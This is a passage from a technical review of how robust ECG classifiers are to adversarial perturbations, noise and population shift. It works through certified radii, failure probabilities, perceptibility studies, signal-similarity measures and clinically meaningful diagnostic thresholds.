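Some apparent shifts come from flaws in the original test. *Artificial Intelligence for Myocardial Infarction Detection via Electrocardiogram*, a scoping review, found studies of heart attack detection that reported accuracies of 99% or more after splitting the data at random. Random splitting can put recordings from the same patient into both the training and test sets. Under stricter tests on new patients or outside data, accuracy typically fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, for example from 99.92% to 95.49%. In some settings with a larger shift, it fell from about 99% to about 55%.

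Rhythm tasks seem to transfer better. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) trained networks to detect atrial fibrillation from six PTB-XL leads, and their AUROC stayed above 0.93 on three outside databases. *Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation* addressed the harder problem of identifying patients with intermittent atrial fibrillation from ECGs recorded during normal rhythm. Its models did about as well in suburban practices and hospitals abroad, which all used different ECG machines, as at the urban hospital that supplied the training data.

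None of these studies shows whether the new population lay inside a given Wasserstein ball, and this would be hard to find out because different patients' heartbeats don't line up in time. For the simple ECG with 1 mV spikes used earlier, two recordings with beats at different moments are about 44 mV apart in L2 distance. Even two samples of patients from the same hospital would therefore look tens of millivolts apart, far more than a budget of 0.01 mV.

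A change of device is easier to measure. If two machines record the same patients at the same moment, the distance between each pair of recordings measures how far the device alone has moved the signal, and the average of these distances is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two samples. But this method doesn't measure a change of patients. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* lists many differences that paired recordings can't capture, including age, other illnesses, referral patterns and the quality of the reference labels.

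Tests at several hospitals remain the most direct evidence, and the number of hospitals matters as well as the number of patients. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) kept three of its ten sites out of development and tested on 4,092 patients there. That is plenty of patients for estimating performance at those three sites, but three is a very small sample of hospitals. Even if the three were chosen at random and the classifier did well at all of them, the one-sided 95% binomial upper limit on the share of hospitals where it fails would be 63%. Lowering that limit to 5% would require testing at 59 hospitals without a failure.

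## What each guarantee says about the same classifier

It is easier to see how a worst-case radius, a failure probability under noise and a bound for a shifted population relate when the classifier is simple enough for a tester to calculate all three by hand. Nobody can calculate them exactly for a deep network.

### An alarm that averages 40 samples

Suppose an alarm averages the voltages, measured from the baseline, of 40 consecutive samples from one ST segment in one lead (80 ms at 500 Hz). It goes off if the average is above 0.1 mV. One recording averages 0.05 mV, and the alarm is right to stay silent. The recording's margin, the distance from its average to the threshold, is 0.05 mV.

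A perturbation δ changes the average by (δ₁ + … + δ₄₀)/40. If no sample changes by more than ε, the average can't change by more than ε either, so the L∞ radius is 0.05 mV. For the L2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|δ₁ + … + δ₄₀| / 40 ≤ ‖δ‖₂ / √40,

so the L2 radius is 0.05 · √40 ≈ 0.316 mV. Both radii are exact, and the same perturbation reaches both limits. Raising all 40 samples by 0.05 mV has an L∞ size of 0.05 mV and an L2 size of 0.316 mV, and any larger rise sets off the alarm.

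For any linear classifier, the radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. This norm is the sum of the absolute weights for L∞ perturbations (here 1) and the square root of the sum of the squared weights for L2 perturbations (here 1/√40). *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) uses this rule to replace the search for the worst perturbation with a formula.

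Raising the ST segment uniformly is therefore the most efficient way to set off the alarm, and it is also the change the alarm is meant to detect.

### The same noise level, two failure rates

If each sample receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 mV, most of the noise cancels in the average, leaving a standard deviation of 0.05/√40 ≈ 0.0079 mV. The margin is 6.32 times as large, so the failure probability is 1 − Φ(6.32) ≈ 1.3 · 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in eight billion.

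If all 40 samples instead share a single random offset with the same standard deviation, none of the noise cancels. The margin is then one standard deviation, and the alarm fails with probability 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16%. Each sample has the same distribution in both cases, so a report that gives only "Gaussian noise, 0.05 mV" barely constrains the failure rate.

Real noise lies in between, because neighbouring samples tend to be correlated. If every pair of samples has correlation ρ, their average has standard deviation 0.05 · √((1 + 39ρ)/40) mV. A correlation of 0.1 raises the failure probability to 0.2%, more than ten million times the figure for independent noise.

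*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that random noise has to be about √d times as large as the worst perturbation to change a linear classifier's answer, where d is the number of inputs. The alarm has 40 inputs, so the factor is about 6.3, and independent noise would need a typical L2 size of about 2 mV to cause as many failures as the offset does at 0.316 mV. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives a similar factor for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. The alarm's weights are all equal, like the values of a constant offset, so the offset changes the alarm's output as much as any perturbation of the same L2 size can.

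### A population of identical margins

Finally, suppose that the alarm is right about every patient in a population and that every recording has the same margin of 0.05 mV. Changing one patient's result takes an L2 movement of 0.316 mV. If the average movement across the population is at most 0.0316 mV, a shift can change the results of 10% of patients by moving only their recordings.

No shift within that budget can raise the error rate above 10%. This follows from Sinha and colleagues' dual form, with an error counted as a loss of 1 and the penalty γ set to 1/0.316 per millivolt. The penalty for changing a result is then at least as large as the loss it adds, so φ_γ is zero and the bound is γB = 0.0316/0.316 = 10%.

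Assuming equal margins makes the classifier look more robust. If the margins are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 mV, their average is still 0.05 mV, but the same budget is enough to change the result for 32% of patients, because a shift can start with those closest to the threshold.

| Result | Who is covered | Against what | Confidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output can't change (L∞ radius 0.05 mV) | This recording | Any change of up to 0.05 mV per sample | Certain | Silence stays correct throughout the ball |
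| Output can't change (L2 radius 0.316 mV) | This recording | Any change with an L2 size of up to 0.316 mV | Certain | Silence stays correct throughout the ball |
| Failure probability 1.3 · 10⁻¹⁰ | This recording, on average over noise | Independent noise, 0.05 mV per sample | Exact probability | Gaussian noise, no correlation |
| Failure probability 16% | This recording, on average over noise | Shared random offset, standard deviation 0.05 mV | Exact probability | Gaussian offset, same for all samples |
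| At most 10% of results change | The population, but no particular patient | Any shift with an average L2 movement of up to 0.0316 mV | Certain | Equal margins, unchanged labels |

The results in the confidence column are this strong only because the alarm has a known formula. Without the formula, a tester would have to run the alarm on about 23 billion noisy copies, with no failures, to show at 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1.3 · 10⁻¹⁰.

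Certifying the alarm by randomized smoothing would also shrink the L2 radius. With 100,000 noisy copies, 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.1 mV, the certified radius for the alarm would typically be about 0.31 mV, close to the true value. With σ = 0.05 mV it could not exceed 0.19 mV, even if the classifier raised the alarm on every copy.

### Which guarantees imply which

**Converting between norms.** An L2 radius of 0.316 mV over 40 samples implies an L∞ radius of 0.316/√40 = 0.05 mV. This conversion is exact for the alarm because its weights are equal. A tester who didn't know which samples the alarm reads would have to divide by √60,000 instead, and would get only 1.3 µV. In the other direction, an L∞ radius of 0.05 mV implies an L2 radius of only 0.05 mV, less than a sixth of the true L2 radius.

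**From worst case to noise.** A certificate for a set S covers noise that stays inside S. For other noise, it gives only

P(failure) ≤ P(δ lies outside S).

Uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 mV always stays inside the alarm's L∞ ball, so it cannot cause a failure. The independent Gaussian noise leaves the L2 ball 47% of the time and stays inside the L∞ ball in only about two cases in ten million. The L2 certificate therefore limits the failure probability only to at most 47%, and the L∞ certificate limits it only to almost 100%, although the true probability is one in eight billion.

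**From noise to worst case.** *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows that a linear classifier's failure rate under independent Gaussian noise determines its L2 radius. The alarm's failure rate corresponds to an L2 radius of 6.32 × 0.05 = 0.316 mV.

But this relies on the boundary being flat. A defect could make the alarm also go off whenever the 40 samples come within an L2 distance of 0.005 mV of one particular waveform that lies 0.01 mV from the recording. The L2 radius would then fall from 0.316 to 0.005 mV, while the failure rate would stay practically the same, because independent noise would hit this tiny region with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. Randomized smoothing would restore nearly the whole radius, but only for the smoothed alarm.

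A limit on how far a classifier's output can move guarantees that the label won't change only if the limit is smaller than the margin. If no sample changes by more than 0.1 mV, the alarm's average can't move by more than 0.1 mV, but the alarm can still go off. In the brain-signal tests in *When Certificates Fail*, a PGD attack with ε = 0.25 cut one network's accuracy by 25.7%, even though the limit on how far its output could move held for all nine subjects.

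**Between pointwise balls and populations.** The Wasserstein distance comes in different orders. For order p, *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as

W_p = min over pairings (E[dᵖ])^(1/p),

where d is the distance between paired recordings. Orders 1 and 2 correspond to the average and root-mean-square budgets already described, and infinite order limits the largest movement. If every patient needs a movement of r to change the result and the budget is B, the share that can change is (B/r)ᵖ. For the alarm and a budget of 0.0316 mV, that is 10% at order 1, 1% at order 2 and one in ten billion at order 10. At infinite order it is zero.

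The infinite-order ball is the population version of an ordinary norm ball. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) explains that a distribution lies within an infinite-order distance ε of the original exactly when their recordings can be paired so that none moves by more than ε. Choosing the worst allowed perturbation for each recording therefore produces a distribution inside the ball, and no distribution in the ball has a higher average loss. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the highest average loss in the ball equals the average of each recording's worst-case loss if the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) includes the same result. Pydi and Jog's version moves the recordings of each label separately, so the share of patients with the disease stays fixed here too.

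An average can't exceed a maximum, so the order-1 ball of a given radius contains the infinite-order ball of that radius. A guarantee for the order-1 ball is therefore the stronger one. Pointwise certificates still imply an order-1 guarantee for a smaller budget. If the classifier is both correct and certified to radius r for a share q of patients, a shift with an average movement of B can produce an error rate of at most

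(1 − q) + B/r,

because at most a share B/r of patients can move by r or more. With q = 90%, r = 0.316 mV and B = 0.0316 mV, the limit is 20%.

### Scores under the smooth attack

*CPR* compares several defences on PTB-XL under Han and colleagues' smooth attack. Its own method trains an encoder with two branches, one for the P, QRS and T waves and one for the background, so that the diagnosis depends on the waves. The table gives F1 scores.

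| Defence | Unaltered recordings | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, a denoising method | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the smooth attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Training on the attack used in the test gave the best score. The denoising method did worse than no defence. Randomized smoothing helped, but its score still fell by 0.17. Its certificates guarantee that answers won't change within the certified radius, so the attack presumably went beyond that radius on many recordings.

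CPR and randomized smoothing both score 0.632 under one attack. This score measures empirical robustness, although the paper states that CPR "matches the certified robustness" of randomized smoothing. A certified result would give the share of recordings that are both correctly classified and certified at each radius, along with σ and the confidence level. *CPR* reports no certified radii and no σ, and it doesn't clearly state the ε behind these scores.

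*CPR* also offers a proof that a linear encoder at its training optimum is unaffected by perturbations outside the P, QRS and T waves. This would be a worst-case guarantee for a signal-shaped set, but the proof is flawed. It relies on the training loss counting errors only inside the waves, which doesn't stop the encoder from using the background. If the background helps to predict the waves, using it lowers the loss.

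### How robustness transfers in practice

Training sometimes protects against more than the guarantees imply. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (Shao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used single-lead rhythm strips. An undefended network was 42.6% accurate under the smooth attack and 39.1% accurate under ordinary PGD with ε = 10. Training on the smooth attack raised these figures to 80.4% and 78.6%, even though the full L∞ ball contains many perturbations that aren't smooth. *SCAR* found no such transfer from training on its own attack, which visibly alters the waveform.

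The attacker's knowledge of the network mattered more than smoothness in some of these tests. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first. This distilled network was 76.8% accurate when Shao and colleagues built the smooth attack on an undefended network, but 50.8% accurate when they built it on the distilled network.

At larger ε, a classifier can be far more accurate under smooth perturbations than under attacks that search the full ball. Chen, Si and colleagues trained CASLCNet on PGD with ε = 0.1. On MIT-BIH heartbeats at that ε, its accuracy was 91.6% under white noise, 89.6% under the smooth attack and 85.3% under PGD, as expected if PGD searches the largest set most thoroughly. At ε = 0.3, accuracy was 78.2% under the smooth attack but 23.2% under PGD. On the CPSC 2018 recordings, accuracy under the smooth attack rose from 84.9% to 86.4%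 as ε increased from 0 to 0.1, so this attack, like FGSM on the same network, was poor at finding perturbations that cause errors.

The clearest comparison of noise with worst-case attacks comes from photograph classifiers. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. In one example, a network trained on uniform noise kept its correct answer 99.12% of the time under noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, but its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 0%. A network trained on projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks scored 99.63% under the same noise and 46.34% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that worst-case training generally brings robustness to noise "for free", but not the reverse.

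The word "free" overstates the result, because the noise scores count only the photographs that each network classified correctly without noise. That was 94% of photographs for the noise-trained network and 84% for the PGD-trained one. Out of all photographs, the noise-trained network got about 93% right under this noise and the PGD-trained network about 84%. The order reversed only under stronger noise, and at a level of 0.12 the noise-trained network got about 66% right and the PGD-trained network about 80%.

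Weak attacks can also make noise training appear to give worst-case protection. When Zhang and colleagues applied Robey and colleagues' method, the network's accuracy was 33% under 20 steps of PGD but zero under AutoAttack.

On ECGs, worst-case training didn't reliably protect against noise far above the ε used in training. *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* trained networks on PGD with ε between 0.005 and 0.1, then added white noise at levels up to 0.6. Accuracy dropped sharply for all of them as the noise increased. A network trained with a penalty on large gradients still had more than 70% accuracy at 0.6. Under a PGD attack at 0.01, however, that network was only slightly more accurate than the one trained on PGD at the same level (68% versus 64%).

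Robustness to one kind of noise may not carry over to another either. In *TRACE*, the proposed classifier had the highest F1 score on PTB-XL under Gaussian noise among the models trained with the same procedure, but two of the others scored higher under slow drift. The alarm shows how this can happen even at the same noise level, since averaging removes independent noise but not a shared offset.

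Finally, robustness to an attack does not necessarily help a classifier with new patients. *CPR* tested its PTB-XL networks, without retraining, on recordings from another database, Chapman-Shaoxing. On unaltered recordings, the baseline's F1 score fell from 0.796 to 0.546, and CPR's fell about as much, from 0.793 to 0.541. Under the smooth attack, CPR scored higher than the baseline on the new data (0.437 against 0.392).

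## What ECG readers notice and how closeness is measured

The main evidence that attacked ECGs still deserve their original labels comes from two small studies in which people looked at the traces.

### Two specialists and the smooth attack

Han and colleagues showed 250 pairs of single-lead strips to two readers, a board-certified medicine specialist and a cardiac electrophysiologist. Each pair consisted of an original strip and the same strip after the smooth attack. The readers judged whether both strips belonged to the same rhythm class, and on average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%.

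This suggests that the attack left the rhythm readable, but the task was easy. A reader can answer "same" just because the two traces look nearly identical, without diagnosing either. The paper also describes no control pairs, such as two copies of the same strip, so the 3.5 pairs that the readers put in different classes may reflect ordinary inconsistency.

For each of two attacks, the readers also tried to pick out the altered trace in 100 pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% for the smooth attack, on which the electrophysiologist scored 65% and the other specialist 59%. Someone guessing would get 65 or more pairs right only about 0.2% of the time, so the electrophysiologist could evidently see some difference. They would get 59 or more right about 4% of the time, so the evidence that the other specialist could see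 a difference is weaker.

If readers guess whenever they can't see the difference, a score of 62% means they saw it in 24% of pairs, and 95% means they saw it in 90%. Han and colleagues' results support calling the smooth examples "hard to distinguish" from the originals, but their paper calls them "indistinguishable". Readers in a clinic don't have the original trace for comparison, so they would probably notice fewer of the altered ones. Confirming this would require a test that shows readers one trace at a time, with some traces unaltered.

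### Crowdworkers and cardiologists

Chen and colleagues recruited 57 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the ECGadv attacks. In each trial, participants saw an original ECG and two altered versions, and chose the version they thought was closer to the original. The attacks minimized the roughness measure d_smooth, the L2 norm or a combination of the two. Each of the three comparisons had 600 trials with five votes per trial, for a total of 9,000 judgements.

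| Comparison | Preferred version | Trials won | Trials won by 4 or 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth or L2 | Smooth | 81.34% | 58.67% |
| Combined or L2 | Combined | 84.00% | 65.50% |
| Smooth or combined | Smooth | 59.67% | 31.83% |

If everyone had guessed, the smooth version would have received four or five votes in about 19% of trials, so the preference for it over L2 is real. But it is only relative, and the closer of two versions may still look altered. The study also doesn't show that d_smooth predicts how similar people find two ECGs in general. A constant offset of several millivolts has a d_smooth of zero, yet anyone would notice it on a fixed axis.

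In a stricter test, three cardiologists classified 48 traces in random order, without knowing which were altered. The set contained 12 originals (six normal, three with atrial fibrillation and three with other rhythms) and 36 altered versions of them. All three gave every altered trace the same class as its original.

This held even for the L2 versions, which the crowdworkers found less close. Chen and colleagues show an L2 example with runs of small peaks that they call almost impossible in a heart rhythm. They report that the cardiologists attributed the subtle perturbations to instrument noise and classified the traces by the intervals between beats. A reader can therefore notice a perturbation without becoming suspicious or changing the diagnosis.

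None of the 36 altered traces led to a changed diagnosis, but the 95% upper limit on the rate of changed diagnoses is still about 8%. That limit is optimistic because the 36 traces came from only 12 originals. Twelve independent traces without a change would give an upper limit of 22%. Having three cardiologists read the same traces doesn't increase the number of patients.

Both studies used rhythm classes on single-lead traces. A cardiologist can classify the rhythm correctly from the intervals between beats without looking at the ST segment, so the results are almost no evidence about classifiers that detect heart attacks.

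A more recent physician review covered more waveform features but didn't involve attacks. *ECG-RSI* (2026) describes a method for editing one chosen feature of an ECG, such as heart rate or QRS width. Two physicians independently compared 240 edited ECGs, 40 for each of six features, with the originals. They judged that the other features had stayed the same in 79% of cases (95% confidence interval 73% to 84%). The physicians agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Neither attack study reports such a figure.

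### How big 10 µV looks

ECG paper normally uses a scale of 10 mm per millivolt and 25 mm per second. At this scale, a change of 10 µV moves the trace by a tenth of a millimetre, or a tenth of the smallest grid square. On a screen with 96 pixels per inch, that movement is less than half a pixel.

This makes the 95% score for ordinary PGD puzzling. If Han and colleagues' ε = 10 means 10 µV, the steps in the square waves were at most 20 µV high, or 0.2 mm on standard paper. Square edges may be easy to spot even at this size, or the specialists may have seen enlarged traces. Fourfold enlargement would turn a 10 µV change from 0.1 mm into 0.4 mm, which is much easier to see. The paper gives neither the unit nor the display scale, so the 95% and 62% scores might not hold for the printouts clinicians use.

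How noticeable a change is also depends on how the data is displayed. Chen and colleagues plotted two lists of numbers between −1 and 1, which differed by 0.1 in a few places, both as line curves and as gray-scale images. The differences are easier to see in the curves, which is one reason Chen and colleagues don't trust norms borrowed from image research.

Gogolou, Tsandilas and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Similarity Perception in Time Series Visualizations*, tested how the way brain recordings (EEGs) are displayed affects which ones look similar. Eighteen volunteers chose which of four signals most resembled a given one. With line charts, they picked the best match by dynamic time warping (DTW) 1.87 times as often as the best match by Euclidean distance, on average. With strips of color, the ratio was 1.23.

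In a second experiment, with 18 other volunteers, people who saw line charts tended to favour matches from measures that ignore differences in amplitude and vertical offset. An ECG reader who did the same could make dangerous mistakes, since amplitude can decide the diagnosis. However, the volunteers weren't medical experts, and Gogolou and colleagues chose signals for which the measures disagreed.

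### Signal-to-noise ratio and PRD

A numerical measure needs no readers. Most of the measures for ECGs come from research on compression, where engineers want to know whether a compressed recording is still usable. The most popular is the percentage root-mean-square difference (PRD):

PRD = 100 · √( Σ δᵢ² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² ),

where x̄ is the recording's mean voltage. PRD is the L2 size of the perturbation as a percentage of the L2 size of the recording. If the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) uses the same average power, it contains the same information:

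SNR = 40 − 20 log₁₀(PRD).

A PRD of 10% is therefore 20 dB, and a PRD of 1% is 40 dB.

*A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Evaluation of ECG Signal Quality* (Němcová, Smíšek and colleagues, 2018) reviews more than 40 measures and warns that many papers don't report whether they subtracted the mean. Files in the MIT-BIH database include a constant offset of 1,024 units, or about 5 mV. For the simple ECG used earlier, with twelve 1 mV spikes in ten seconds, leaving this offset in would turn a PRD of 8% into 0.2%.

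Both measures also ignore where in the heartbeat the change falls. Němcová and colleagues describe a compression method that mostly removes noise and has a worse PRD (10%) than one that distorts the ST segment (5%), even though the first leaves a recording that is easier to diagnose.

The table shows these measures for one lead of the simple ECG. The DTW distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, with no limit on warping.

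| Perturbation | PRD | SNR (dB) | DTW distance (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µV up or down on every sample | 8% | 22 | 0.7 |
| Delay of one sample | 18% | 15 | 0 |
| 0.1 mV ST elevation in every beat | 25% | 12 | 0 |
| 0.1 mV baseline wander | 57% | 5 | At most 5 |

The first perturbation is the closest to the original by PRD, but the smooth attack fooled Han and colleagues' network on most recordings with changes no larger than this. Baseline wander has the highest PRD, although it is usually harmless. Němcová and colleagues cite work that associates a PRD below 9% with good or very good quality for particular compression methods. On this ECG, every perturbation of up to 10 µV would meet that limit, even if it fools a classifier.

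### Structural similarity and time warping

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing. It compares two signals x and z through their means μ, their variances σ² and their covariance σ_xz:

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_z + c₁)(2σ_xz + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_z² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_z² + c₂)).

The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical signals score 1. Software usually averages the index over many small windows. *One Frame, Full Heartbeat* (2026), a paper on heart scans, uses SSIM because it tracks perceived image quality better than a measure based on squared pixel errors. *ImputeECG* (2026) applies SSIM to ECGs in which a network has filled in missing stretches, and separately compares diagnostic features of the waveforms.

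The SSIM between two ECGs can depend heavily on how the software scales the voltages. For example, a perturbation might raise a flat ST segment from 0 to 0.1 mV. In a window that contains only this segment, both variances are zero, so only the means matter. If the voltages are in millivolts, with a range of 2 mV and the usual c₁ = (0.01 × range)², the SSIM is 0.04, which is close to the worst possible score for this window. If the software first maps voltages from −0.5 to 1.5 mV onto a scale from 0 to 1, the same ST elevation scores 0.98. An SSIM value for an ECG therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the scaling, the constants and the window length.

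DTW ignores small delays, as intended, but in the table it also ignores the ST elevation. Each spike in the original passes through 0.1 mV on its way down. DTW can match this single sample to the entire raised segment without adding to the distance, and the flat stretch before the next beat absorbs the difference in length. If DTW may match only samples no more than 8 ms apart, warping can hide at most about a tenth of an 80 ms segment.

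### Comparing diagnostic features

Weighted diagnostic distortion (WDD) compares the features that a cardiologist would measure. Zigel and colleagues (2000), in *The weighted diagnostic distortion (WDD) measure for ECG signal compression*, introduced it with features such as P wave duration, the QT interval, the shape of the T wave and ST elevation. Software first locates the waves in both recordings, then extracts 18 features from each and calculates

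WDD = 100 · Σ λₖ(Δβₖ)² / Σ λₖ,

where Δβₖ is the normalized difference in feature k and λₖ is its weight.

The weights largely determine what the score means. If they are all equal, a change of 1 in a single feature gives a WDD of 5.6%, and so does a change of about 0.24 in each of the 18 features. The single-feature change could be a new ST elevation in an otherwise identical ECG. According to Němcová and colleagues, the person who set the weights in the original study wasn't a cardiologist.

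WDD also depends on software finding the waves. Němcová and colleagues calculated it only for beats in which their program found all eight boundary points in both recordings. A perturbation that hides the P wave could therefore remove the affected beats from the calculation without raising the score. The rule would also exclude beats in atrial fibrillation, which has no P waves.

Changes outside the 18 features don't affect the measure of closeness. This is a serious gap for classifiers that detect low ejection fraction or pulmonary hypertension, because nobody knows which features those classifiers rely on.

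### Agreement with cardiologists' ratings

Zigel and colleagues compared WDD with the ratings of three cardiologists, who assessed ECGs compressed by four methods. In tests of this kind, readers first score a compressed recording without seeing the original. They then rate its similarity to the original from 1 to 5 and say whether the diagnosis would differ. The cardiologists' ratings correlated better with WDD than with PRD. This is good evidence for comparing diagnostic features, but the errors came from compression and were not designed to fool a classifier.

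Other measures have matched such ratings well. Wavelet-energy-based diagnostic distortion (WEDD) splits the signal into frequency bands, calculates a PRD for each and weights the bands by their energy. In research that Němcová and colleagues review, WEDD put 95% of signals in the correct one of five quality groups. They also cite a finding that SNR matches cardiologists' ratings better than PRD does. If both formulas subtract the mean, they always rank signals in the same order, so any advantage of SNR must come from its logarithm.

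Němcová and colleagues had two experts judge leads I and V1 of 125 recordings at 33 levels of compression. All recordings stored with more than 0.8 bits per sample (the originals had 16) kept their diagnostic information. With stronger compression, the experts saw pacemaker spikes disappear, and in some recordings bumps appeared that a reader could mistake for P waves.

The review recommends combining eight measures, including SNR, PRD, WEDD and the largest change to any sample. This recommendation has less support than it might seem, because Němcová and colleagues chose the measures largely by how sharply they changed around 0.8 bits per sample and how consistent they were across leads, and didn't correlate them with the experts' ratings of individual recordings.

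Research on brain scans has a similar gap. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) found that only 18 of 263 studies reported both a pixel-based measure and a reader assessment on the same data, and none reported a rank correlation between the two. In one study from that review, two neuroradiologists reached the same main diagnosis from fast and slow scans in 65 of 66 cases, although they found the fast scans noisier and more distorted, a result similar to ECGadv's.

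### Equal SNR, different outputs

Even a measure that agreed perfectly with cardiologists might not predict what a classifier does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *ECGGuard* about watermarks, which hide information such as a patient identifier in the ECG signal itself. They compared three watermarking methods at the same SNR of about 11 dB, using 49,634 short single-lead segments from MIT-BIH and a classifier they had trained on unmarked recordings.

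| Watermark | SNR (dB) | Ventricular beats detected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.86% | 89.08% |
| ECGGuard | 11 | 83.41% | 89.74% |
| SchurMark | 11 | 69.17% | 92.63% |
| DCT-SVD | 11 | 33.05% | 90.01% |

SNR evidently doesn't determine the classifier's output. Overall accuracy hides missed abnormal beats, because most of the beats are normal and the watermarks pushed the classifier towards calling beats normal. SchurMark raised accuracy while the classifier missed about twice as many ventricular beats.

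*ECGGuard* argues that even a high SNR can't guarantee an unchanged diagnosis. The watermark results alone don't show this, because 11 dB isn't a high SNR. It corresponds to a PRD of 28%, and all three watermarks are visible in the paper's example. When the researchers retrained their method for 25 dB, the classifier detected 85.11% of ventricular beats, slightly more than without a watermark. A fourth method, with an SNR of 86 dB, left the predictions almost unchanged.

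Attacks provide better evidence. Unlike a watermark, Han and colleagues' perturbations were designed to change the output, and they would have an SNR of at least 22 dB on the simple ECG. ECGGuard's good result also came from design, since its training penalized changes in the output of the classifier used in the table. Without the penalty, that classifier detected only 49.87% of ventricular beats. Separately trained classifiers still lost 10.3 percentage points on average, and 34.9 in the worst case, when the penalty was used. No clinicians read the watermarked traces, so the study doesn't show whether the missed beats still looked abnormal to a human reader.

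## When two ECGs are clinically equivalent

A changed output counts as an error only if the altered ECG still deserves the original answer. Norms and similarity scores can't settle that, because the right answer depends on what the ECG is for. Two ECGs, x and x′, are clinically equivalent for a stated use if a competent reader who knows the same facts about the patient should report the same finding, treat it with the same urgency and recommend the same next step:

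A(x, c) = A(x′, c).

Here c is information about the patient, such as age, sex and symptoms, and A is the combination of finding, urgency and next step. What A includes depends on what the classifier is used for. If 0.2 mV of ST elevation is added to a recording of atrial fibrillation, the result is equivalent to the original for a device that only reports rhythm, but not for an emergency department looking for heart attacks.

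The parts of A don't always change together. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues) argues that confusing two diseases with similar treatments does less harm than confusing two with different treatments. Some ECG findings also share a treatment. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026) lists several patterns that suggest a blocked coronary artery without the classic ST elevation, such as an ST segment that slopes upward from below the baseline into a tall T wave. A perturbation that turned classic ST elevation into this pattern would change the finding, but the patient would still need the artery opened at once. The two ECGs aren't equivalent, but confusing them is a much smaller mistake than missing the blockage.

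### Small changes that cross a threshold

The working diagnosis of a heart attack with ST elevation, as Mills and colleagues define it, requires new elevation in at least two neighbouring leads. Readers measure it at the J point, where the QRS complex ends and the ST segment begins. The criteria don't apply to patients with a thickened left ventricle or left bundle branch block. The table converts millimetres on paper to millivolts and adds the conventional limits for the QRS complex and the QT interval, which are not part of that definition. (The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and QTc is its length corrected for heart rate.)

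| Feature | Patients | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| ST elevation, V2–V3 | Men under 40 | 0.25 mV |
| ST elevation, V2–V3 | Men 40 and over | 0.2 mV |
| ST elevation, V2–V3 | Women of any age | 0.15 mV |
| ST elevation, all other leads | Everyone | 0.1 mV |
| ST depression, flat or sloping down | Everyone | 0.05 mV |
| QRS duration | Adults | 120 ms |
| QTc | Men / women | About 450 / 460 ms |

Whether an ECG meets the ST-elevation criterion for myocardial infarction depends on the patient as well as the waveform. An elevation of 0.17 mV in V2 and V3 meets it in a woman but not in a man, and 0.22 mV meets it in a man of 45 but not in a man of 35. The elevation must also be new, so it doesn't count if the same elevation was already there on last year's ECG. A robustness test that stores one correct label per waveform can't account for the patient's sex, age or earlier ECGs.

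Guidelines also differ. The Brazilian *III SBC Guidelines on the Analysis and Issuance of Electrocardiographic Reports* apply the higher limits to V1 as well as V2 and V3. A 50-year-old man with 0.15 mV of elevation in V1, 0.2 mV in V2 and none in the other leads therefore meets the international criteria but not the Brazilian ones.

When a measurement is near a diagnostic threshold, a tiny perturbation can change the reading. If a 45-year-old man has an ST elevation of 0.195 mV in V2 and V3, adding 10 µV to both ST segments takes him over the threshold, and 10 µV is the usual budget for attacks meant to be imperceptible. Time warping of at most 8 ms can start a QRS complex 8 ms early and end it 8 ms late, which lengthens a normal QRS duration of 110 ms to an abnormal 126 ms. At 60 beats a minute, the same warp could lengthen a man's QTc from 440 to 456 ms.

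No measure of visual closeness can fully capture clinical equivalence. Suppose a flat ST segment is raised to 0.3 mV in thirty steps of 10 µV. Each trace looks the same as the one before it, but the first and last call for different care, so at least one step must separate two traces that look alike but aren't equivalent. A test can accept either answer near the threshold, but its designers must then specify how wide that zone is.

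### Large changes that leave the reading alone

Baseline wander of 0.1 mV in every lead has an L2 norm several times that of a diagnostic ST elevation in two leads, but a cardiologist reading the rhythm would ignore it. A constant offset of 1 mV on every sample has an even larger norm and does not change any reading, because readers measure voltages from the baseline.

For heart attacks, whether wander matters depends on its speed as well as its height. Readers compare the J point with the flat stretch just before the QRS complex, roughly 100 ms earlier. A wave of amplitude a and frequency f can change the difference between two points a time t apart by at most

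2a · sin(πft).

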